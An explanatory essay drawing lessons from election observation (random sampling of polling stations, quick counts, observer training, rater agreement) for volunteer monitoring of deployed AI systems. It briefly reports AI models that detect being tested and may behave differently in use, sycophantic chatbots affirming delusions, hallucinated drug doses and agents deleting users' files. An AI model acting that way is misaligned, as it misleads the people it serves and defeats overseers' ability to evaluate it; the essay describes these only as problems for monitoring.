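# Lessons from election observation for monitoring deployed AI systems with volunteers

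## What election observers do, and what monitoring a deployed AI system means

Election observation is the organised watching of an election by people who do not run it. Observers watch officials open polling stations, hand out ballots and count votes, then publish what they saw. Citizen observers, who are trained, nonpartisan volunteers from the country that is voting, do much of this work. Their method goes back to 1986, when a citizens' movement in the Philippines collected results from most of the country's polling stations and added them up itself. Groups in more than 50 countries have since used refined versions at nearly 170 elections, according to *Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that trains observers.

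A deployed AI system is an AI model in use by the public or by organisations, together with the product around it, such as a chatbot app or an agent that operates software for its user. Monitoring such a system means finding out how it behaves in use, after the tests that came before release. The provider, which is the company that runs the system, can draw on its own records. It is much less clear whether a large network of volunteers could also detect harmful behaviour reliably. Election observers have long experience of a similar problem, because they are outsiders checking a process that somebody else controls.

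### An election day

Officials at a polling station begin by showing that the ballot box is empty, then seal it and account for the blank ballots they have received. Observers have to arrive early to see this. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which sends missions to elections in its member states, wants observers there at least an hour before the doors open, according to its *Election Observation Handbook*.

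During voting, officials check each person's identity, find the name on the voter list, cross it off or take a signature, and hand over a ballot. The voter marks it alone and puts it in the box. Observers look mostly for small, physical signs, such as a run of signatures in the same handwriting, a wad of ballots lying together in the box, two people in one booth, or a local official with no reason to be in the room.

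When voting ends, officials seal the slot of the ballot box and put the unused ballots away, often cancelling them first so that nobody can add them later. Then they open the box and compare the number of ballots with the number of signatures on the voter list. They sort the ballots, count them and write the totals on a results sheet, which many countries call a protocol. Where practice is good, they post the results outside the station and give copies of the sheet to the parties' representatives.

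The sheets then go to a regional office, which adds up the results from its stations, and a national office adds up the regional totals. This is called tabulation. In OSCE's experience, fraud is more likely during counting and tabulation than during voting. Tabulation is also the hardest part to observe. Brothers and colleagues point out that an observer at a regional centre cannot know whether someone altered a sheet on the way there, and can easily miss a wrong sum when a computer is adding thousands of numbers. Copies of the station sheets are therefore valuable, because anyone who holds one can compare it with the official figure for that station, provided the authorities publish results for each station.

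### Who watches, and what they can see

Political parties send their own agents to polling stations. ACE's *Monitoring*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of elections, explains that in most countries these agents may do more than observe. They can object on the spot, sign the results sheet or refuse to, keep a copy, and help their party run a parallel count from the copies. A party with an agent in every station knows a great deal, but its opponents have a reason to doubt its reports because it wants to win.

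International missions support no candidate, but they have few people and little time. OSCE sends out its short-term observers in pairs. Each pair visits about ten stations on election day without announcing its route, and stays 30 to 60 minutes at each. Both observers must agree on one form per visit. At closing time they pick one station and stay for the whole count. They may point out problems to officials, but they give no instructions and never sign a results sheet. Even a station on their route therefore goes unwatched for most of the day, and the mission receives roughly ten forms about voting for each form about counting, although it is more concerned about counting. OSCE therefore treats its figures on the count as a sign of trends and relies more on observers' written comments.

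Citizen observers are more numerous and can stay in one place. The *Declaration of Global Principles for Non-partisan Election Observation and Monitoring* (2012), issued by their international association, the Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors (GNDEM), requires observers to be impartial towards every party and free of political, economic or other conflicts of interest. Their organisations must be open about their funding. In the method that Brothers and colleagues describe, an observer follows one polling station from setup until officials announce its result. The observer sees nearly everything in that room but misses what happens elsewhere, such as threats on the road to the station or the rigging of a voter register months earlier. Citizen groups try to cover these gaps with mobile teams and long-term observation before the vote.

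### Who can see a deployed AI system

Developers test AI models before release, but the tests don't closely match real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

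The same report lists hallucination (a confident statement with no basis) and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them when the truth calls for something else) among the problems found after release. A hallucinated drug dose is dangerous medical advice, and a sycophantic chatbot may assure a deluded person that the neighbours really are listening through the wall. An agent with access to a computer may delete files that the owner wanted to keep. The owner will probably notice the missing files, but the patient may never learn that the dose was wrong, and the deluded person may be pleased with the conversation. Any monitoring scheme that relies on user complaints will therefore receive far more reports of some harms than of others.

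The provider is best placed to monitor a deployed AI system because its logs hold the transcripts (records of conversations and agents' actions), and it can search them in bulk. But a company that develops a model and sells access to it may not know what happens inside a customer's product unless the customer monitors use and passes the information back. Each user sees only their own conversations.

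Outsiders can see hardly any of a deployed AI system's conversations with the public. Logs may contain personal data that the law forbids a company to share without consent, and Rao and colleagues note that privacy commitments to business customers can block sharing too. One participant in the workshops behind their report complained that efforts to monitor incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Outsiders can always put their own questions to a system. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online manipulation, did this for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), its evaluation of chatbots' answers to questions about elections. Work of this kind shows how a system answers researchers, but not what the public asks or what answers they get, which remain in the logs.

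Election observers also have to work around secrecy, because nobody may watch a voter mark the ballot. But most of what they look for happens outside the booth, where several people can see how ballot boxes and tally sheets are handled. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the harm occurs in a private conversation, and someone outside that conversation learns nothing about it.

### A designed sample or an open call

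Organisers of volunteers can gather evidence in two ways. The first, sample-based observation, places trained observers at a random sample of polling stations so that the findings describe the whole country. Brothers and colleagues explain that if 10% of the stations in the sample opened late, then about 10% of all stations did. When the observers also collect each station's results to estimate the national result, this is called a parallel vote tabulation, or quick count. NDI has called it PRVT since 2023.

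In open reporting, the organisers publish a phone number or web form and take reports from anyone who sends one, rather than from a sample. The practice began with Ushahidi, a platform that let Kenyans report violence by text message or online after the December 2007 election. By 2019 organisers had run more than 19 such missions in over 14 countries, according to *Scaling Crowdsourced Election Monitoring* (2025). Ushahidi's *Election Monitoring Guide* distinguishes crowdsourcing, which aims to get as many people as possible to report, from collecting statistically representative data, and adds that a group can combine the two.

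A random sample is useful for estimating how often something happens but much less useful for finding out whether it has happened at all. An open call for reports has the opposite strengths. Suppose a country has 20,000 polling stations and armed men enter five of them. A random sample of 1,000 stations will miss all five about three times in four, while an open line may well receive a call from each within minutes. Now suppose the open line receives 300 messages about stations that opened late. Perhaps 300 stations did, or 3,000, or only 60, with five voters writing in about each. Observers can't tell from the messages, because they don't know how many people saw a late opening and didn't report it, or how many would have written in if they had seen one.

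The same holds for AI. One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose, but even two hundred don't establish the base rate, meaning how often this happens across all uses of the system. They could be all the bad answers given to many millions of medical questions, or a small fraction of fifty thousand bad answers. A provider who says the problem is extremely rare may be right, but outsiders cannot check that from the transcripts alone.

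Serious election observers collect both statistics and reports of individual incidents, and keep the two separate. They fill in a standard form for the statistics and immediately send a critical incident report when something grave occurs.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A volunteer network for AI would inherit neither the calendar nor the map that election observers take for granted. The main differences are these.

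| Elections | Deployed AI systems | What it means for volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed day | Continuous use, while versions change | Watching never ends, and findings go out of date |
| A public list of polling stations | Private conversations | Outsiders have no list from which to draw a sample |
| One count, with an official result to check | Many kinds of harm, often with no official figure | Somebody must define each harm before anyone can count it |
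| Thousands of local officials | One model, copied everywhere | A single fault can reach every user, and testers can look for it from anywhere |

The missing list is the most serious of these. Citizen observers draw their sample from the final list of polling stations, which the authorities usually release only shortly before the vote. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame, and only a chatbot's provider has anything like one for its conversations. Volunteers can donate their own conversations, but they are not typical of all users, and they choose which conversations to share.

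Volunteers monitoring an AI system have an advantage over election observers because many users share the same model. Election observers need many people in many places because finding a crooked official in one district tells them little about the official in the next. Anyone who asks the right question may find a fault in a widely used model, and a tester can ask again the next day, whereas officials count a ballot box once. But outputs vary, so one good answer proves little, and a quick test in English will not reveal a fault that appears only in Tamil or only after weeks of intimate conversation.

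### First attempts to join the two fields

The fullest attempt so far is NDI's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, a January 2026 guide for citizen observers who want to monitor generative AI in elections. People from 26 countries contributed to it and to a companion guide, according to NDI's *Citizen Observers Counter Emerging Digital Threats in Elections*. Much of *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* covers AI-made campaign material such as deepfakes. One chapter covers election offices that use AI, and another covers the behaviour of models, but only as sources of information for voters.

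For that task, NDI recommends a fixed list of questions about voting procedures, candidates and the credibility of the election. Observers ask several chatbots the questions in the same order and in every relevant language. They record the date, the chatbot's version and the exact words of each answer. They test the chatbots as close together in time as they can, because an update between tests would spoil the comparison.

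The guide's worked example is from Sri Lanka. In 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a group that supports democratic institutions, put 18 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek in English, Tamil and Sinhala, giving 216 combinations of question, chatbot and language. Graders scored answers about voting procedure from 0 to 3 and answers about political issues from 0 to 2. The chatbots frequently gave false or misleading information on topics such as registration and election timing. People asking in Tamil or English were more likely to get biased or inaccurate answers than people asking in Sinhala.

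The scale for voting procedure gives a refusal 0 and a false or misleading answer 1, so a chatbot that misinforms voters would have a better average than one that declines to answer. Most voters would surely prefer the refusal. A larger limitation is that the findings cover only 18 questions, all chosen by the researchers. To learn what voters actually ask, NDI suggests interviews, surveys and requests to the companies for aggregate usage figures, which the companies can refuse to provide.

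Large volunteer networks have only a small part in this design. NDI expects a small central team to do most of the testing and the nationwide network mainly to report how people use AI in their areas. It also tells observers to leave to others any concerns that don't directly affect elections, such as the effect of chatbots on mental health. This is sensible for an election group with a tight budget, but it leaves out some of the harms that matter most in everyday use.

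Genevieve Shea, who has served as an international observer for the US government in Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan, has proposed a more detailed framework along similar lines. It exists as a funding proposal for $35,000 to cover about four months' work on an open toolkit, with prompt libraries, testing protocols, templates for recording results, and guidance on interpreting them. Shea planned to consult specialists in AI evaluation so that users would not overstate their conclusions, and named Latvia's October election as the likely pilot. The toolkit would test answers to questions about elections, so it would not cover dangerous doses or deleted files either.

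## How a random sample of polling stations checks a national result

Before citizen observers used samples, they tried to cover every polling station, as in the Philippines in 1986. The National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (NAMFREL) had ties to the Catholic Church and to business that helped persuade politicians it favoured no party. It recruited 200,000 volunteers for the 1984 legislative elections, according to NDI, and more than 500,000 for the 1986 snap election called by President Ferdinand Marcos. The volunteers passed on the result of each polling station they could reach, in what NAMFREL called Operation Quick Count. The election specialist Larry Garber told International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, that the aim was to send in the totals faster than the election commission.

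The official count gave Marcos 53.6% and the opposition candidate, Corazon Aquino, 46.1%, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Edsa and governmental legitimacy*. Thirty-five of the commission's tabulators had walked out, alleging that someone was manipulating their work in Marcos's favour. NAMFREL's tally put Aquino about 715,000 votes ahead. Mass protests and an army revolt drove Marcos from the country ten days after parliament declared him the winner.

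But NAMFREL's count covered only about 70% of the stations. Officials had shut volunteers out of four provinces, armed men had chased them away elsewhere, and in some areas the movement had no organisation. The missing stations were therefore far from a random 30%. If they were about as large as the others, Marcos needed only some 56% of the votes there to overtake Aquino, and he could plausibly have claimed that much in his own strongholds. The count could not prove on its own who had won, but together with the walkout it was powerful evidence that the official figures were false.

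### Chile in 1988

Two years later Chileans voted Yes or No on another term for their military ruler, General Augusto Pinochet. The country had about 22,000 polling stations. The Committee for Free Elections (CEL), a citizens' group that had NDI's help, collected results from a statistical sample of them.

The Latin American Studies Association (LASA) had a delegation in Chile that day, and its *Plebiscito* describes the evening. At 7.30 a deputy interior minister, Alberto Cardemil, announced results from 79 stations, with Yes ahead. At about nine CEL released its figures from 735 stations, with No ahead. At ten Cardemil reported 677 stations, with Yes still ahead. The two counts were now about the same size, but CEL's came from a designed sample and turned out to be very close to the final result, 54.7% for No and 43.0% for Yes. Some officials considered announcing a Yes lead based on more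 than a million votes. Even a count that large would not have shown who was winning, because they would have had to pick the stations carefully to get a Yes lead.

The American ambassador had warned Washington that Pinochet planned to use violence to stop the plebiscite if he seemed to be losing, according to cables published by the National Security Archive. But at midnight the leader of a right-wing party that backed Pinochet and had seen CEL's count said on television that No appeared to have a majority. The head of the air force said much the same at one o'clock. The other members of the junta refused to sign a decree giving Pinochet emergency powers, and Cardemil conceded at two.

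Brothers and colleagues write that CEL's forecast led to the concession, but LASA's account supports a smaller claim. The opposition had its own count from party agents at the stations, and the air force and police had their own information, all of which agreed with CEL's forecast. The sample added a figure from people who were not campaigning for either side, in time to make a difference.

### Drawing the sample

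The work begins with the sampling frame, the complete list of polling stations. It has to list every place where officials count ballots separately, so a school with six counting rooms has six entries. A station missing from the list cannot be selected, however large the sample. If enough citizens vote abroad to affect the outcome, the list should include the stations abroad too.

Next, the statistician stratifies the list, sorting the stations into groups whose voters are likely to differ, such as provinces, or towns and countryside. Each group gets its proportional share of the sample. Otherwise, an unlucky draw could pick too many stations from the capital.

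Drawing a random sample can be simple. In Peru in 2001 there were 90,780 stations and the observers wanted 1,020, or one in every 89. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*, a chapter of its older handbook, explains how to do this with 89 numbered slips of paper in a hat. The slip drawn was 54, so the sample consisted of stations 54, 143, 232 and so on down the list. The handbook's method starts by shuffling the list, in case its order follows a pattern. *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), an explainer from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, recommends a random draw that takes every nth station within each electoral district, which keeps the geographic spread.

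Once the sample is drawn, nobody may change it. Coordinators will want to replace stations that are a day's journey away, tiny, or in a district where the organisation knows no one. Brothers and colleagues forbid this, as well as redrawing the sample to get a more convenient one. Stations that are hard to reach tend to vote differently from those beside a main road, so each swap biases the sample towards places that are easy to reach.

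The organisers publish their method but keep the chosen stations secret until election day. WFD warns that disclosure could enable manipulation or disruption. Someone with the list could have officials follow the rules at the 1,500 sampled stations and break them elsewhere, or could alter the results at those stations to match a false national total. They could also bribe or threaten the observers much more easily.

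Finally, trained observers have to reach the sampled stations, stay until officials announce the result and report it. The organisers need reports from essentially all of these stations. Brothers and colleagues consider this fieldwork harder than any of the statistics.

### Why the size of the country hardly matters

Take a yes-or-no question about each station, such as whether it opened late. If a share *p* of the *n* sampled stations did, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

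margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 10% of 1,500 sampled stations opened late, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,500), or about 1.5 percentage points. The observers can report with 95% confidence that between 8.5% and 11.5% of all stations opened late. This means that if they repeated the draw many times, about 19 in 20 of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

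The formula omits the number of stations in the country, *N*. This number has a small effect on the margin, because a sample that covers a large share of the stations leaves less to estimate. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 − *n*/*N*). The table applies both formulas to sample sizes that Brothers and colleagues list, for a problem found at 10% of stations.

| Election | Stations in the country | Stations in the sample | Share sampled | Margin of error |
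|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro 2020 | about 1,250 | about 270 | 22% | ±3.2 points |
| Serbia 2020 | about 8,250 | about 500 | 6% | ±2.5 points |
| Nigeria 2019 | about 120,000 | about 1,500 | 1.3% | ±1.5 points |
| Indonesia 2004 | about 500,000 | about 1,500 | 0.3% | ±1.5 points |

Observers in Montenegro covered more than a fifth of the country's polling stations and observers in Indonesia covered one in 330, yet Montenegro's margin of error was twice as wide. A rule such as "watch 10% of the stations" therefore makes no sense, because it would waste effort in a large country and cover too few stations in a small one. Brothers and colleagues advise observing every station when an election has only about 150.

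Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many stations. Going from 1,500 to 6,000 would narrow the range for late openings from 1.5 points either side to less than 0.8, but the organisers would have to find, train and supervise another 4,500 people. Most groups use between 500 and 1,500 stations. Public trust also affects the choice of sample size, since people who distrust statistics may dismiss a small sample however sound it is. Brothers and colleagues suggest including at least some stations in every district, so that no community feels left out.

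### Votes come in clusters

Vote shares need a different formula because the observers sample stations at random, not individual voters. People who vote at the same station tend to live near each other and vote alike, so the 400th ballot from a village adds little information to the first 399. A sample of 1,000 stations with 400 voters each contains 400,000 votes. If these were treated as independent draws, the first formula would give a margin of about 0.15 points for a candidate near 50%, which is far too small.

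The calculation therefore has to start from the differences between stations. For station *i*, let *mᵢ* be the number of valid votes and *aᵢ* the candidate's votes. Let *p* be the candidate's share across the whole sample, *n* the number of stations and *m̄* the average number of votes per station. Then

margin = 1.96 × √( Σ(*aᵢ* − *p·mᵢ*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)·*m̄*²) )

The term *aᵢ* − *p·mᵢ* is how many more or fewer votes the candidate won at that station than their average share would give. If all stations are the same size, the formula simplifies to 1.96 × *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidate's share from station to station. If *s* is 20 points and there are 1,000 stations, the margin is 1.96 × 20 / √1,000, or about 1.2 points. That is eight times the naive figure, so those 400,000 votes carry about as much information as 6,250 votes drawn individually from across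 the country.

The spread depends on the country's politics. In Ghana in 2012, observers estimated the leading candidate's share with a margin of error of 1.3 points. In Kenya in 2013 the margin of error was 2.7 points, because many stations gave a candidate either around 95% of the vote or around 5%. Brothers and colleagues point out that nobody can know the spread before the votes are in, so organisers cannot promise a particular margin of error in advance.

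NDI's older handbook uses a less careful method. It calculates the Peruvian sample size as if observers were sampling individual voters, with a target margin of error of 0.32 points at 99% confidence. It then divides the required number of voters by 160, the average per station, to get 1,020 stations. The chapter acknowledges that the real margin of error will be larger. With a 20-point spread between stations, it would have been about 1.6 points, five times the target. In a close race, observers who believed the smaller figure could have declared the wrong winner or accused an honest election commission of fraud.

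### Missing reports do more damage than a small sample

All these formulas assume that every sampled station reports. Suppose that 10% don't, and that a candidate has 70% support at those stations and 50% at the others. The candidate's true support is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70, or 52%, but the observers will estimate 50%. The error is the missing share multiplied by the difference in support, here 0.1 × 20, or 2 points, so a larger sample with the same share missing would not reduce it.

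A bigger sample can even make matters worse, because it makes observers more confident in a wrong estimate. With the 20-point spread from before, going from 1,000 reports to 4,000 cuts the stated margin from 1.2 points to 0.6, but the estimate is still 2 points off. A complete sample of 400 stations would have a margin of 2 points, but the observers would at least know about that uncertainty.

The stations with missing reports are rarely a random selection. They are in places with no phone signal or bad roads, or where someone has thrown the observer out. Analysts can try to compensate by giving extra weight to reports from similar stations, but this means guessing how the missing places voted, often from official data that people already distrust. Brothers and colleagues advise against this weighting when estimating results. The older handbook recommended drawing extra stations in advance,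 at least half of them in rural areas. That restores the number of reports, but remote stations where observers can report may still differ from those where they can't.

When NDI published that advice, groups running their first count typically got about 75% of their reports within three hours, and no large count had ever received all of them. With a quarter of the stations missing and the same 20-point difference, the early estimate would be off by 5 points. Mobile phones, smaller samples and rehearsals have since improved this. Between 2015 and 2021, observers in at least 21 countries achieved completion rates above 98%, according to Brothers and colleagues. At 98%, the error in this example falls to 0.4 points.

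### Zambia in 2021

The method worked as intended in Zambia's presidential election of August 2021, when President Edgar Lungu ran against Hakainde Hichilema. The Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a coalition of faith-based organisations, stratified the list of 12,152 polling stations by province, district and constituency, then placed observers at 1,500 of them. The sample matched the country closely. Eastern province, for instance, had 11.8% of all stations and 11.8% of the sample (CCMG, 2021).

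By noon on the day after the vote, more than 99% of the observers had reported. CCMG withheld its estimates until the election commission had announced results for 155 of the 156 constituencies. It said later that it would have published them sooner if it had seen any sign of manipulation. It estimated Hichilema's share at between 57.7% and 60.5%, well above the 50% needed to avoid a second round, and the official figure was 59.4%. Lungu's range was 37.1% to 39.7%, and the official figure was 38.4%.

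The margins of 1.3 to 1.4 points also show how much clustering matters. At the estimated turnout, the sampled stations held about 610,000 votes. If those votes had been drawn independently, the margin would have been around 0.12 points.

Two days after the vote, Lungu called the election "not free and fair" and said that attackers had chased his party's agents from stations in several provinces, according to VOA News' *Zambian Opposition Leader Hichilema Takes Early Lead in Presidential Vote* (2021). CCMG's observers recorded that Lungu's party had agents at 98% of stations during the count, and that they accepted the station's result at 98%. According to NDI, these figures countered claims that the party's agents had been absent in three provinces. Even the three smallest of Zambia's ten provinces contained a fifth of its stations, so the figures are consistent with some violent expulsions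 but not with an absence on that scale.

Lungu conceded, and power changed hands peacefully. The sample's contribution is hard to judge because Hichilema won by nearly a million votes, and a defeat of that size is difficult to deny.

Comparisons of this kind can go wrong when the two percentages have different denominators. The Electoral Commission of Zambia's *Zambia Election Results* now lists Hichilema at 57.51%, slightly below CCMG's range. The commission appears to have divided by all ballots, including rejected ones. Without the rejected ballots, his share is about 59%, well within the range.

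### A close result and a false one

Zambia's previous election, in 2016, was a much harder test. A candidate also needed more than 50% to avoid a second round, and Lungu officially got 50.4%. CCMG (2016) estimated 50.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points. The official figure was well inside the resulting range of 47.7% to 52.7%, but the range also included results below 50%. The sample gave no sign of large-scale manipulation, but it could not show whether Lungu had cleared the threshold. Cutting the margin to 0.4 points, the gap between his official share and 50%, would have taken about forty times as many stations by the simple formula, which in practice means nearly all of them.

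In August 2026 the official result fell outside the range. CCMG again sampled 1,500 stations, this time out of 13,529, and received results from 1,491.

| | CCMG's range, 2026 | Official result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hichilema | 54.3–57.7% | 60.5% |
| Brian Mundubile, his main opponent | 40.7–44.0% | 37.9% |
| Turnout | 52.9–54.1% | 57.2% |

An official result just outside the estimated range doesn't necessarily show manipulation, because one range in twenty misses the truth by chance. In 2021, the official share of rejected ballots was a tenth of a point outside its range, and no one alleged fraud. CCMG (2026) states that an official result outside the range shows manipulation, which is too strong for such near misses. But in 2026, Hichilema's official share was 4.5 points above the estimate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million samples. The nine missing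 reports can't explain the gap either. If every vote at those stations had gone to Hichilema, the estimate would have risen by only about a quarter of a point.

CCMG traced the difference to 30 constituencies where official turnout was far higher than it had estimated from its sample. Its estimates for individual constituencies are less reliable than its national estimate, because 1,500 stations spread over 226 constituencies leave only six or seven in each. But some of the differences were very large, as in Solwezi North, where official turnout was 93% and CCMG's estimate was 46%.

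The most direct evidence came from 24 sampled stations for which observers could also see the figures recorded at the regional tally centre. At 13 of them the figures matched exactly. At ten, Hichilema's party had gained an average of 178 votes between the station and the tally centre, while its opponents' totals had stayed the same. At the remaining station, Mundubile's party had gained ten votes. In one constituency, Mongu Central, all nine sampled stations matched although official turnout was 34 points above the estimate, so the extra votes there presumably came from unsampled stations or were introduced when the station totals were added up. Comparing the sample with the official total revealed these extra votes, which comparing station sheets would have missed.

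CCMG concluded from its sample both that Hichilema had won with more than half the vote and that somebody had added votes to the total. A sample cannot overturn a result, so CCMG could only call on the commission to publish the figures for every station.

### Leaving out the results

A parallel vote tabulation uses the results that the sampled polling stations announce. If officials have stuffed ballot boxes or kept the opposition's supporters off the voter register, the sample will reproduce the distorted result, and observers may vouch for a bad election. Brothers and colleagues therefore tell groups to examine their data on voting and counting first, and to publish no estimate of the result if the problems are widespread.

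Sometimes a group decides before an election not to release the results from its sample. The Zimbabwe Electoral Support Network did this in 2013, after finding large disparities in voter registration between ruling-party and opposition areas, biased media and growing intimidation. It still put observers at a random sample of polling stations, as usual, so it could measure what happened on election day. It found that large numbers of urban voters had been unable to vote.

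Sample-based observation is easier to do well without the vote tabulation. If observers report that 92% of stations opened on time and the truth is 93%, nobody will draw a different conclusion, but a one-point error in a vote share can change the apparent winner. Some groups start with the simpler method to build their skills, and some add an estimate of turnout as a halfway step. The simpler method also suits parliamentary elections with many constituencies, where checking the results would take a separate sample for each seat.

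### What the method needs

Observers need the complete list of polling stations early enough to draw the sample and recruit people near the chosen stations, so election authorities can block a count by releasing the list late.

Observers must also be able to stay in one station from before it opens until officials announce the result. Some countries make them move around or leave during the count. An observer who has seen only part of the day can still copy the final figures, but can't vouch for how officials arrived at them.

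For this check to work, officials have to count the ballots where people cast them. If they take the boxes to a central hall first, or mix in large numbers of postal ballots, the station no longer has a result that an observer has followed from the beginning. The check may still be possible if observers can travel with the boxes and keep them in sight the whole way.

Almost every sampled station has to report. Before committing, organisers need to know that observers can reach remote districts as well as the capital and work there safely. If fighting closes off a region, the group can still publish what its observers saw elsewhere, but it no longer has an estimate of the national result.

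## Recruiting and training observers to record the same things

Reports from every sampled station are of little use unless different observers would give the same answer about the same event. If some observers count a station as late at 8:05 and others only at 9:00, the finding that 10% of stations opened late depends partly on who was watching. The margin of error doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if every answer were correct. Organisers therefore choose and train observers carefully, and ask them questions that leave little room for opinion.

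### Choosing observers

A group with a sample of 1,500 stations can be more selective than a movement that needs half a million volunteers, as NAMFREL did in 1986. Brothers and colleagues want reliable people who can easily read official documents, fill in forms and use a phone. They exclude current or recent party members and employees of the election authority. Observers may hold political opinions, but many groups make everyone, from observers to data clerks, sign a code of conduct that commits them to impartial work.

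Observers usually live near their sampled polling station, so the group is less likely to lose a report because someone missed a bus. But where neighbours might threaten a local observer, an outsider may be safer.

Organisers have to recruit observers in a rush because the list of polling stations comes out late. They can recruit supervisors earlier, since each one covers a whole area. Some groups recruit and train 5–10% more observers than they need, to replace people who drop out.

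Organisers who recruit in a hurry may end up with whoever is easiest to find. Indigo, a citizen group in Côte d'Ivoire, expected this to leave it with few women observers in 2020, especially in remote areas. It told supervisors in the cities to try to recruit only women, offered to phone parents who worried about their daughters spending nights away, and set aside money for childcare during training. In the end, 47% of its observers were women and 63% were under 35.

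### Training and rehearsal

Training lasts at least one full day, in groups of 15 to 20, as close to election day as possible so that people remember it. Brothers and colleagues put voting procedures, the forms and the reporting system before the background on election observation. Participants practice filling in forms and sending them in, and many organizations test them before and after training. If the mistakes show that only one observer is confused, that person needs more practice or a replacement. If a whole training group is confused, the trainer may be at fault, and if every group is, the form probably needs changing.

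With 10% in reserve, a sample of 1,500 stations means training 1,650 people in at least 83 sessions. Organisers can do this in three ways:

- **Master trainers.** The central team trains a small number of skilled teachers, who then train all the supervisors and observers. Everyone gets much the same lesson, but a few trainers need a long time to get through 83 sessions.
- **Step-down training.** The central team trains the supervisors, who train their own observers. Many sessions can take place at once, and observers get to know the person they will report to. But a good supervisor may be a poor teacher, so the quality varies.
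- **Self-paced online training.** Each person takes a course alone, which is cheap and convenient. NDI considers it the weakest for quality control, because organisers can't easily tell whether participants have understood.

Brothers and colleagues generally prefer master trainers and recommend online courses mainly as a supplement or refresher, although these courses may be the only option in closed societies. Organisers of AI monitoring would be tempted to rely on them because their volunteers could live anywhere. Small live sessions by video, with practice transcripts and a test, might avoid some of the weaknesses of online courses.

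After training, most groups hold two full simulations, in which every observer sends in trial reports at set times. The second checks whether faults found in the first have been fixed. If observers understand a question differently, the organisers explain it again or drop it. Simulations also show which observers have quit without telling anyone, while there is still time to send a reserve.

### Questions about visible facts

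Even well-trained observers will disagree if the form asks for a judgement. NDI's *Assessing an Election's Quality with a PVT/Quick Count* gives "Did the polling station open on time?" as an example of a bad question. One observer may count a station as open when the officials have arrived, another when the first person votes. They may also disagree about whether 6:25 is "on time" for a 6:00 start.

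In NDI's improved version, observers record when the first voter cast a ballot by choosing one of four answers: before 7:00, between 7:00 and 8:00, after 8:00, or did not open. Analysts then decide what counts as late, so the observers don't have to. However, a station that was ready at 6:00 but had no voters until 7:10 would look late. The sample form in Brothers and colleagues' handbook avoids this problem by having observers record when the station was ready for the first voter, but trainers then have to explain what "ready" means.

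A question should also cover only one thing. "Did all voters put their ballot in the box and sign the list?" has no correct answer if they did one and not the other. Questions should ask about things an observer can see, not about an official's intentions. Omissions are harder to notice than actions. The ACE Project describes how one broad question from a 1984 handbook, on whether officials identified voters as the law prescribed, has become several narrow ones, such as whether officials checked identity documents and whether voters signed the list.

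Forms have to be short because observers work from before dawn until late at night. NDI's older advice was to ask 12 to 15 questions, and groups rarely used more than eight of them in their election-day reports. Brothers and colleagues put the limit at about 20 questions on procedure. They have observers pick from fixed answers because nobody has time to sort through 1,500 written descriptions on election night. Observers record the details of a serious problem on the separate critical incident form.

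Observer groups can't anticipate everything when they write a form, so some leave a few questions blank to fill in later. The idea came from Georgia in 2012, when long queues outside polling stations in the capital started rumours of overcrowding. The International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy, a Georgian observer group, wrote a new question that day and phoned every observer in its sample to ask it. The observers reported that 97.5% of stations were not crowded inside.

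### Little evidence on accuracy

There appear to be very few published measurements of how accurately observers fill in these forms. The closest is Schmeets's (2011) work on OSCE's forms in *International election observation and assessment of elections*, which concerns consistency rather than accuracy. OSCE asks its teams to rate each polling station overall, from very good to very bad, with no middle option. The ACE Project doubts that such ratings are reliable, since observers with different experience will disagree about how bad "very bad" is.

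Schmeets compared the ratings with the specific problems that observers ticked on the same forms. For 13 missions, he combined 24 kinds of problem into a single score, which had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of stations rated bad or very bad, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Kosovo in 2001, observers rated 1.9% of stations bad or very bad, and the problem score was 0.74. In Georgia in 1999, the figures were 21.3% and 3.19.

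Observers as a group therefore seem to give worse ratings where they record more problems. But the same people filled in both parts of the form during the same visit. If they missed ballot stuffing, they would have left the box unticked and given the station a good rating, so the correlation would have stayed high.

OSCE observers work in pairs and fill in one form together, so any initial disagreement between them goes unrecorded. If each observer filled in a form before talking to the other, OSCE would have thousands of comparisons after a single election. Citizen groups usually have only one person in each polling station, so they can't compare observers this way.

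### Measuring agreement about transcripts

Volunteers who judge AI outputs have an advantage over election observers because a transcript doesn't change. Two people can read it separately, and organisers can compare their answers. The simplest comparison is the percentage of transcripts on which they agree, but this is misleading when most transcripts are harmless.

Suppose two raters each read the same 100 transcripts. Both call 10 of them harmful and 75 harmless. Of the rest, the first rater alone calls eight harmful, and the second alone calls seven harmful. They agree on 85% of the transcripts, but they would have agreed on 82% even if the second rater had marked every transcript harmless without reading any.

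Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first rater called 18 of the 100 transcripts harmful and the second called 17 harmful. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "harmful" 0.18 × 0.17, or about 3%, of the time, and both would have said "harmless" 0.82 × 0.83, or about 68%. Chance agreement is therefore about 71%. The raters actually agreed on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which is slightly less than halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). Of the 25 transcripts that at least one rater called harmful, both called only 10 harmful.

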